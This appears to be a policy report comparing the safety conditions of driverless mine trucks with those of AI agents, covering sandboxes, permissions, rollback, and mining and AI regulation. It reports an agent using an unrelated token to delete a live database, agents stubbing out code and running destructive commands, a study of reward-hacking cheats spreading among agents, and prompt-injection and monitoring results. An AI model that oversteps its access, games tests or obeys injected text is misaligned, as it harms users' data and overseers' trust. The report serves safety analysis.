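It is far too early to judge the safety of these trucks from their record. Aurora's trucks have covered 440,000 miles, and Waymo's cars cover several times that in a week. Even if nobody had been hurt in Aurora's miles, the rule of three would only put the rate below 6.8 injury crashes per million miles. That limit is over four times the human rate on city streets in the institute's study, and highways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

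A fixed route also doesn't make stopping safe. A truck travelling at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second, and if it stops in its lane, traffic may approach from behind at the same speed. Pulling onto the shoulder is often safer, but the truck then needs the kind of knowledge of its surroundings that Cruise's car lacked.

### How much came from mining?

Little evidence suggests that the safety of robotaxis came from lessons learned in mining. Waymo bases its case for deployment on its own analysis, simulation and road testing, and doesn't cite the record of driverless mine trucks. The central technique of the haulage system, reserving a stretch of road, has no equivalent on a public street. Both industries use maps and remote staff, but engineers in each could easily have adopted them independently.

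The clearest documented transfer of technology went from roads to mines. In 2007 a Carnegie Mellon University car, sponsored by Caterpillar among others, won the Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The following year Caterpillar and the university announced plans to adapt software from the race for use in haul trucks. Chris Urmson, who led the car's technical development, later ran Google's self-driving project and is now Aurora's chief executive. The concept of the operational design domain also came to mining from road vehicles.

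Some companies have brought experience from industrial sites to public roads. Volvo's autonomous-truck division, which is involved in the Texas highway service, has run trucks at a limestone mine in Norway. Kodiak is reusing the core system from its oilfield trucks. Both companies may have learned a good deal about maintenance and remote supervision from this work, but neither has published evidence of how much it improved highway safety.

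Waymo introduced its robotaxis in small steps on public roads, beginning with safety drivers and a limited part of Phoenix. Its success is good evidence for gradual expansion, but almost no evidence that a good record at a closed site such as a mine predicts safety on a street.

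## Which site conditions can be recreated for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using software, files, websites or other tools. If the agent works only on a copy of its operator's files, the operator can recreate nearly all of a mine's conditions. That is much harder with an open-world agent, whose tasks bring it into contact with people, websites and systems that its operator does not control, just as a robotaxi company does not control the roads its cars use.

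Two software projects from the spring of 2026 show how much an agent's surroundings matter. In one, agents rewrote a large program and did little lasting damage, while in the other an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds.

### A rewrite that could be thrown away

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

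Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this account isn't neutral. But the new version is in use. The programmer Willison (2026) looked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files.

The port could be checked against the old program, whose behavior it had to match. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On one operating system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running, and reports that none were skipped or deleted.

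At least two other agents looked for faults in each agent's code, seeing only the changes and none of the author's reasoning. Sumner tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The port was reversible because the agents worked on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the original untouched. If the port had failed, Sumner could have abandoned the branch and lost only time and about $165,000 of model use. Merging the branch into the main code didn't release it, so the team could keep looking for problems before most users got the new version.

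By July the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version of Bun and broke in the new one, about one for every 28,000 lines of code, and had fixed them all. In one case, a placeholder value limited Bun to about 270,000 file names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects needed more. Presumably no test had used more than the new limit.

### A deletion in live data

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent running an older Claude model was working in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of its systems. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

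1. The agent ran into a problem with mismatched login details.
2. It searched for a token (a digital key) and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
4. The volume held both the live database and its recent backups, so Crane lost access to both.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

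Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the deletion.

Sumner's agents also issued reckless commands, but these did far less harm because the agents were working on a copy. About two minutes after they started on the full set of files, one ran a command that set aside unsaved changes in a folder that other agents were using, and soon afterwards another command discarded changes outright. Sumner changed the instructions and restarted the work. The models were also different, which may be part of the reason for the better outcome.

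### Narrow tasks and few tools

An operator can give an agent a narrow task and a short list of tools, which is the closest equivalent to a haul truck's operational design domain. A customer-service agent might have one tool that looks up orders and another that refunds up to $50. The model only generates requests for these actions. Ordinary software carries them out, and it can reject any refund over $50 regardless of how the request is worded.

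Even a short list of tools can let an agent do a lot. A command line is one tool, but with it an agent can do almost anything the computer can. The PocketOS agent had no dedicated tool for deleting volumes, but it could send Railway the request from the command line.

Many people give agents this kind of access indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of command-line users had let Claude Code run any command without asking. Another 43% had approved general-purpose programs such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same access.

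A narrow instruction also allows more solutions than it seems to. Sumner told the agents to get every part of Bun to compile into a runnable program. They replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but left the program useless. Sumner had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds.

A driverless haul truck stops and waits when its lane is blocked, but a general agent tries other ways to finish its task, including ones its designers never listed. People use agents largely because they do this, but it means that a list of forbidden actions will nearly always be incomplete. A short list of permitted actions is safer, provided that it doesn't include command-line access, which would let the agent do many things that aren't on the list.

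### A sandbox in place of a fence

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code that the operating system enforces. The agent can change files only in its working folder and can reach the internet only through a separate program that controls its connections. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts.

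A sandbox is a stronger boundary than the one around a driverless tractor, which the tractor's own software has to enforce. It doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on why the model tries something. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in Willison (2026), point out that login details can't leak from a sandbox if they never enter it. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the database if it had been running in a sandbox without the token or without a connection to Railway.

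But somebody has to put the boundary in the right place. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged accident with Claude Code from September 2026. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) says the user had told the agent to change only a test copy, but the copy contained a link back to the real files. Staff at a mine made much the same mistake when they set an autonomous drill's digital boundary wrongly and the drill crossed a line of cones.

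Sandboxes also need gates, because most agents have to download something or contact a service. Each permitted connection is a way out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at such connections.

The most serious limit is that an agent's messages have effects outside the sandbox. A haul truck can only hit things near it, but an agent can stay inside its sandbox and still send an email that persuades someone in another country to make a payment. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in its *Incident Report*, a model with internet access acted against a real software project without breaking out of its sandbox.

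Cutting off every outgoing connection would solve this. That might be practical for a job like the Bun port once the agent has the files it needs, but it isn't an option for an agent whose job is to write to customers.

### Permissions in place of reserved road

The closest equivalent to a haul truck's reserved road is a token that works for one project and expires soon after the task. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, and the user chooses which projects they cover.

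Crane had created the PocketOS token to manage web addresses, but it was long-lived and covered everything in the account, like a permanent permit to drive anywhere on the mine. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit such tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

A reserved road also keeps everyone else off, which a token doesn't do. Sumner's agents interfered with one another because they shared a folder. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies, put 16 agents on each, and told the agents to save only specific files.

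Many agents instead ask a person before each risky step, but this works badly. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

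An automated check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check had missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own code. Even so, a gap this large makes it hard to defend constant approval requests as a main protection.

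The automated check is still much weaker than a permission line. If it misses 11% of dangerous commands and the misses are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of six such commands gets through. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases.

The haulage software can work out from the map whether two trucks' stretches of road overlap. It is harder to tell whether an AI agent's command is dangerous, because that depends on what the files are for and who relies on them, which often can't be determined from the command itself.

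### Knowing who is on the other end

Computer services can let each side prove its identity with a token or a login, roughly as site-aware vehicles report their positions. A user can also grant an outside program specific permissions.

Railway can also show people an agent's plans, much as the driver of a grader sees a truck's path on the screen. It collects proposed changes so that somebody can review them before any take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed this review by sending its request straight to an older part of Railway's system.

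That request was authenticated with a valid token, so Railway's software treated it like one from any script that engineers use every day. A valid token confirms that the sender has access but doesn't show whether the action makes sense.

Most of the people and websites that an open-world agent deals with have no such equipment. A mine can turn back a visitor who has no transmitter and no escort, but an agent that researches hotels has to read whatever the hotels, their guests and their advertisers have written.

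Those pages can contain instructions. A language model receives both its operator's orders and a stranger's web page as text, so a sentence hidden in a review might lead the agent to give away the user's card details. Engineers call this prompt injection. Mines have no close equivalent, because a rock on a haul road can stop a truck but can't change its destination.

Defences have improved a good deal. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 hostile scenarios ten times each on several coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with their automated check switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a comparable check.

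All 720 attempts failed. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rule of three puts the attack success rate below about 4%. Counting every attempt would lower that bound to 0.42%, but ten attempts at one scenario are hardly independent. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Unlike a wet road, which doesn't adapt to a truck's brakes, strangers can keep rewriting their pages until something works.

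Authentication doesn't solve this problem either. If a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's email, the agent receives an unverified instruction from a verified sender.

### Records in place of a surveyed map

AI agents have a more current map than haul trucks do. A mine's map gradually goes out of date as digging moves the roads, whereas a computer can list its files exactly at any moment. But that list often leaves out what each file is for, who depends on it, and whether it is a test copy or the real one.

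The PocketOS agent lacked that information. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence of what happened inside a model, but this one fits the facts. Abdelwahab also thinks agents often fail to distinguish staging from live systems.

Sumner did the equivalent of a survey before the Bun port began. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and the result became a written guide. Agents then went through the code and wrote a second guide, which proposed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both guides, and Sumner read them too. Every agent worked from these guides, which had little time to go out of date because the port took only 11 days.

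Few offices keep records like that. Prices, contacts and the rules for who may approve a refund keep changing, and people often remember the exceptions instead of writing them down. A new employee can ask around. An agent might also ask, but only if it finds some sign in the records that they are wrong.

Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that companies write their internal rules in two versions, one for people and one for machines, like a contract in two languages. Romanova compares this with the dedicated tracks and air corridors that help make trains and planes safer than cars. This could well help inside one company, but somebody would have to keep the two versions consistent. The 2014 collision at Jimblebar involved a mismatch of this kind, a junction that was on the map but not marked on the ground. The internal rules also wouldn't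 cover the company's customers and suppliers.

### Stopping and undoing

The ability to undo mistakes is the one condition that can be more favorable for AI agents than for driverless trucks. Software can often restore files to how they were an hour ago, while a collision between a haul truck and a water cart can't be reversed.

Several ordinary tools let people undo or cancel an action. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, and Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion so that users can cancel it. At the time of the PocketOS accident, this delay applied to deletions made on Railway's website but not to requests like the agent's.

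The saved copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a November 2026 accident in which the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. According to Cross, the files could be recovered only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

Undoing an agent's action also works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but if an agent changes a few hundred prices slightly, a 48-hour window for reversing the changes may close before anyone looks.

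An operator can easily stop an agent by ending the program, but this may not leave things in a safe state. If an agent is moving a customer's booking and stops after cancelling the old one but before making the new one, the customer has no booking, and somebody has to finish the job or repair it.

A single database can avoid this by applying all the steps of a change or none of them, but that protection rarely extends across several companies' systems. When Crane restored PocketOS's database from an old backup, it no longer matched the records of the separate payment company, which was still billing newer customers missing from the backup.

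Some actions cannot be undone. For example, the sender of an email can apologise for it, but the recipient has still read it.

### Limits that nobody can measure

An operator can write down an agent's operating domain, but the list may not describe the conditions in which the model works. Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, make this argument in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* about vehicles and other autonomous systems that learn from data. Engineers describe a domain in human terms such as fog, rain and road markings, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions that confuse it may not be on the list. In one of the paper's examples, image-recognition software labelled a piece of street art as a bus.

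Ryan and McDermid think relying too heavily on the human description leads to false confidence, and that more training data would fill only some of the gaps. They would rather probe the model to find where it works, then build protections around the weak spots. They admit they don't yet know how feasible this is.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines a domain for a car that parks itself. For instance, light rain is less than 0.25 cm per hour, and low speed is less than 31 km/h. The car can measure both and work out whether it is inside its limits. The paper doesn't discuss AI agents, but working this out is probably harder for them, because their domains are harder to describe even in human terms.

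The rule "Do not mislead customers" can't be measured, because whether a message misleads depends on what the customer already believes. Software can check that a quoted price is correct, but a correct price can still mislead someone who doesn't know about a fee. A second AI model could review each message and would probably catch many bad ones, but it may have blind spots of its own. This boundary requires judgement, so no sandbox or token can enforce it.

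### When agents share a workspace

Experiments with teams of agents show that an operating condition can matter a great deal even if nobody has listed it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

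Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's work, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

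Vaid traced the high first-round figure to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone that got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that got an empty record without it. Hardly any engineer would think to list such a sentence among an agent's operating conditions, which supports Ryan and McDermid's argument.

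An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mostly before the system had accepted a cheat. When the team chat contained a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted.

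Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that was impossible to complete honestly. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

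Cheating didn't always carry over to later problems either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation than agents that hadn't (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% against 32%). In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

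Still, the study reveals a weakness in the comparison with mines. A haul truck doesn't copy another truck's bad turn, but an agent can read another agent's work and repeat its errors. A sandbox with 64 agents in it protects everyone outside but doesn't protect the agents from one another's mistakes.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. An operator could also keep rejected work out of the shared record, though nobody has yet tested whether that stops the spread.

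### What the restrictions cost

Every restriction removes some of what people want from an open-world agent, but some remove much more than others. Delaying deletion by 48 hours uses a little storage and barely reduces the agent's usefulness. Limiting a token to one project takes a minute or two of somebody's time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new thing the agent needs to do requires more configuration.

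Constant interruptions can also slow work. Anthropic reports that business users who let the automated check replace approval requests produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Part of the difference may be because keener users adopt new features first.

People remove restrictions that annoy them, as a farmer may turn down a tractor's oversensitive sensor. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all approval requests switched off. So a slightly weaker protection that people leave on may prevent more harm than a strict one they disable.

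One sensible compromise is to let the agent work freely on a copy and have a person approve the step that affects the outside world, such as sending the email or releasing the software. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. They may often reject plans over taste rather than safety, but they do seem to read them. People probably review a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones.

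That doesn't work for every job. If a company wants an agent to answer 10,000 customers a day, having a person approve each reply would remove most of the benefit. The company has to rely on the agent's own judgement, as a robotaxi company relies on its software to predict what a pedestrian will do. A good record in a sandbox would be weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with that job.

The table rates how well an operator can recreate each of a mine's conditions, first for an agent that works only on a copy of the operator's files and then for an open-world agent.

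| Condition in a mine | Nearest equivalent | Agent working on a copy | Open-world agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow operating domain | Narrow task, few tools | Reproducible | Partly reproducible |
| Fence | Sandbox | Reproducible | Partly reproducible |
| Reserved road | Limited, short-lived permissions | Reproducible | Partly reproducible |
| Site-aware vehicles | Authenticated counterparties | Reproducible | Not reproducible with the general public |
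| Surveyed map | Accurate records | Reproducible, with preparation | Partly reproducible |
| Braking to a safe state | Stop with rollback | Reproducible | Partly reproducible; not for messages already read |

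## Who controls and answers for the places where AI agents work?

A mine operator controls the site where its driverless trucks work, and answers to a regulator for what happens there. Nobody is in that position for an open-world AI agent, which may use the systems of a dozen different owners in an afternoon. New incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply to companies that train the largest models, but put no duties on a company that only uses an agent or on the owner of a website where it acts.

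Owner control is itself a safety condition, because somebody has to keep the other conditions working together. When rain makes a ramp slippery, a mine operator can lower the trucks' speed limit, keep the water carts away or halt the whole fleet without anyone else's agreement. After the Wilpinjong collision, the mine could add tracking and stop devices on its own authority. If three companies had owned the excavator, the dozers and the ground, each could have waited for the others to pay for them.

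### What a mine operator has to demonstrate

In Western Australia, a company has to explain how it will control the site before autonomous work starts. Under the code of practice from the Western Australia Department of Mines and Petroleum, a company that proposes a new mine submits a project management plan to the regulator. Adding driverless machines to an existing mine counts as a substantial change and calls for an addendum. The plan covers:

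- the system's limits and how it reaches a safe state when something fails
- the boundaries of the autonomous areas and the work people will do inside them
- the training programme and the schedule for building up the fleet
- the procedures for testing the system, investigating failures and handling emergencies

An autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a staffed one, even after the machines lose contact with the control system. The code sets no numerical threshold for this, and the uncertainty over incident rates at Jimblebar suggests that accident statistics alone could rarely show whether an operation meets this standard.

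Once the machines are running, the operator must make sure staff are competent and keep a written assessment. It should also teach everyone on site about the hazards, log changes to the control system, and have a way to isolate the autonomous area and shut the machines down.

Mines divide responsibility to some extent too, because the operator usually buys its trucks from a manufacturer. The code asks the two to agree in writing who does what. The manufacturer tells the operator about any risks that remain in the design, and the operator asks for advice before changing the system. When something goes wrong, the operator investigates and consults the manufacturer.

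Much of the code is advice, and a company may use another method that is at least as safe. But courts can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, and inspectors can refer to it when they order a mine to make improvements or stop an activity. According to *Codes of practice* by DEMIRS, the state's mines department, new safety laws replaced the Act the code was made under on March 31, 2022, but the department considers its older guidance still valid. Safety Solutions' *WA launches Mine Safety Management System code of practice* (2022) reports that the new regulations require a mine operator to have a safety management system in place before mining begins.

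### Four parties instead of one

At least four parties share the powers that a mine operator mostly holds alone:

- The model developer trains the model and can change it. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also cut off every customer at once, which is the nearest equivalent to halting the fleet.
- The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, chooses its tools, permissions and spending limits.
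- The user gives the agent a task and may approve its plan.
- The owners of the websites and systems that the agent uses decide what a page contains, what a login allows and whether anyone can reverse an action.

Suppose a company gives its staff a travel-booking agent built on another firm's model. An employee asks it for a hotel in Newcastle from March 9 to 11. The employee means the city in Australia, but England also has a Newcastle. The table covers four errors the agent could make.

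| Error | Who could prevent it | Who could stop it in time | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in the wrong Newcastle | The user, with a fuller request; the developer or deployer, by making the agent ask | The user, if the agent shows its plan | The user, by starting again |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a hotel's page to choose the dearest room | The website's owner, by removing it; the developer, by training the model to ignore it | The deployer, with a price limit | The user, before payment |
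| Pays for a room that can't be refunded | The deployer, by blocking such rates | The user, if the deployer requires approval | The hotel or booking site, if it is willing |
| Emails the traveller's passport details to the wrong hotel | The deployer, by keeping them from the agent | Probably nobody | Nobody completely; the hotel can delete its copy |

Before payment, the user can fix a mistake free of charge. After payment, the user can't cancel the booking even if they know it is wrong. The hotel can cancel it but has no reason to think anything is wrong. The deployer can shut the agent down at any time, but the booking will still stand.

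The developer may never hear about the error. If the model confuses two towns once in 10,000 bookings, each deployer sees an occasional odd trip and blames the employee. Only someone who collects reports from many deployers would notice the pattern, and only the developer could correct the model. In a mine, the operator and the manufacturer would look into such a fault together, but a deployer may refund the employee without investigating.

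### When one owner holds most of the powers

An agent that works inside a company's own software can operate under conditions much closer to those in a mine. Suppose it orders printer paper through the company's purchasing system, which sends orders to approved suppliers at the end of each day. The company designed the system and trained the staff who use it. The company can also cut off the agent's access and cancel a bad order before the system sends it.

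The developer still controls the model. An update could change how the agent behaves, so the company needs to know about it and repeat its tests, as a mine should after an update to its trucks.

Control was even more concentrated when Sumner's agents translated Bun. Anthropic made the model, owned Bun and employed the engineer in charge, so one company could change almost anything that caused a problem. PocketOS had much less control, even over its own data. Railway decided which deletions took effect immediately, and PocketOS depended on Railway to recover the database.

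An agent can work only on its operator's data and still be in a place that somebody else controls. A company that rents its storage, email and accounting software from three suppliers may have less control over its "internal" systems than it thinks.

On the open internet, no single party holds most of the powers over an agent. A booking site can block an agent but can't correct the deployer's instructions. A developer that cut off its model would stop thousands of harmless agents along with the faulty one, some of them halfway through a task. It couldn't cut off a model that companies had downloaded and were running themselves.

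### A machine defined partly by its place

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) ties an autonomous machine's safety to the place where it works. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode that ensures all its essential safety functions "in its travel and working operations area" without an operator's constant involvement. The manufacturer's instructions must describe that area and its danger zones. Depending on the risks, the machine must either work in an enclosed zone or be able to detect people, animals and obstacles, or both.

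A machine's remote supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its movements and working area, directly or indirectly. An AI agent's supervisor usually couldn't meet that condition. When an agent books a hotel room, for example, the supervisor can watch every step on the agent's screen without seeing what the hotel does with the booking.

Seeing the area isn't enough if events move too fast for anyone to react. *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (de Koning, 2025) proposes judging a machine partly by how well it recognises a hazard and how its response time compares with a human's. That would be a sensible test for AI agents too, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

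The rules apply from January 20, 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, explains that they mainly bind manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers. They therefore affect the place of use mostly through the machine's design and instructions. However, a business that modifies a machine so much that it needs significant new protection has to assess the machine's compliance again.

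De Koning thinks the new rules have made it harder for manufacturers to show that they comply, because nobody knows yet which standards will be enough. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, found no internationally recognised certification for field robots, but describe promising tests from Japan and France. One French test sends a robot along a route that crosses the edge of an irregular field, to see whether it stays inside. Another uses a heated dummy of a child, standing or lying among the crops.

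These rules don't cover an agent that books hotels, because it isn't machinery. The EU's AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account where the staff will use it. But deployers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, whereas a Western Australian mine must assess each worker's competence.

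The AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and the amendment postponed those duties to December 2, 2027. Booking a hotel probably isn't a high-risk use. The amendment also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. In exchange, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including incident reporting, and these should apply by August 2, 2028.

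### What the American laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover developers of "frontier" models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the bill, all such developers must report incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

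California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

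The definition of an incident is very narrow. In California it covers four things:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
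4. a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The PocketOS deletion meets none of these. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. An agent could probably delete the records of a hundred small businesses without anyone having to report it.

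Western Australia's code sets a much lower threshold for reporting. A driverless truck that does not stop when commanded, or leaves its designated area because of a malfunction, is reportable even if it hits nothing, but a truck that fails to start is not.

California's threshold is reasonable in that people give agents enormous numbers of tasks, and an office that received a report of every mistaken booking might miss the report that mattered. But the threshold also excludes most of the kinds of small failure that mines have learned from.

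| | Western Australia's code | EU machinery rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mine operators and system builders | Mainly manufacturers and importers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Covers the place of use | Yes | Mostly through design and instructions | Only the developer's own use | No duties on outside deployers |
| Reporting deadline | Not set in the code | To come | 15 days | 72 hours |

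California's law covers the place where a model is used only when the developer is also the user. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. But the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law has no equivalent of the mining code's test that an autonomous operation be at least as safe as a staffed one.

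A developer also can't report what it doesn't know. New York's governor acknowledged part of this problem when signing the RAISE Act. If an unrelated company has modified the model, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report, according to a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The deployer would probably know more, but the law doesn't require it to tell the developer anything.

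### When the owner has reasons to keep quiet

Owner control can also make a site less safe, because the mine operator that can stop the trucks loses money whenever they stand still. The operator also holds the logs, decides how staff classify each event and chooses what to publish. Staff can obscure incidents unintentionally, as staff at Jimblebar may have done by classifying many incidents as "financial".

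The code leaves some room for the same problem. It lists several events that a mine must report whatever the manager thinks, but its catch-all for other incidents covers only those that could cause harm "in the manager's opinion". Mine operators and manufacturers helped write the code, which probably made it more practical but also gave them a say in what they would have to report.

An AI developer has a similar conflict. It could lose customers by reporting that its model escaped monitoring, and someone at the company has to judge whether the event "materially" increased catastrophic risk. California tries to limit this conflict by protecting employees who raise concerns, banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk and letting the public report incidents. New York also accepts reports from the public, but only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to IRMI, an insurance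 publisher.

Dividing control can make an incident harder to conceal. Crane and Railway published accounts of the PocketOS deletion that differed over the tokens, and outsiders could compare them. By contrast, a mine may hold the only record of a truck sliding off a ramp at night.

A regulator can supply some of that outside scrutiny without breaking up the owner's control. After two trucks collided at Jimblebar in the rain, the regulator ordered improvements. Western Australia also publishes what it learns. SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents* lists recurring problems with mine vehicles in general, such as poor road surfaces and the large share of collisions that involve light vehicles. Owner control has probably made the state's driverless mines safer, but much of what outsiders know about its failures comes from the regulator.

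AI incident reports will be much harder to learn from. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more candidly, and it keeps security weaknesses from attackers. But mines elsewhere could learn that switching off one vehicle can set another moving because the regulator published a step-by-step account of the 2019 boarding incident. With only an anonymised summary, they might have learned just that two machines moved unexpectedly.
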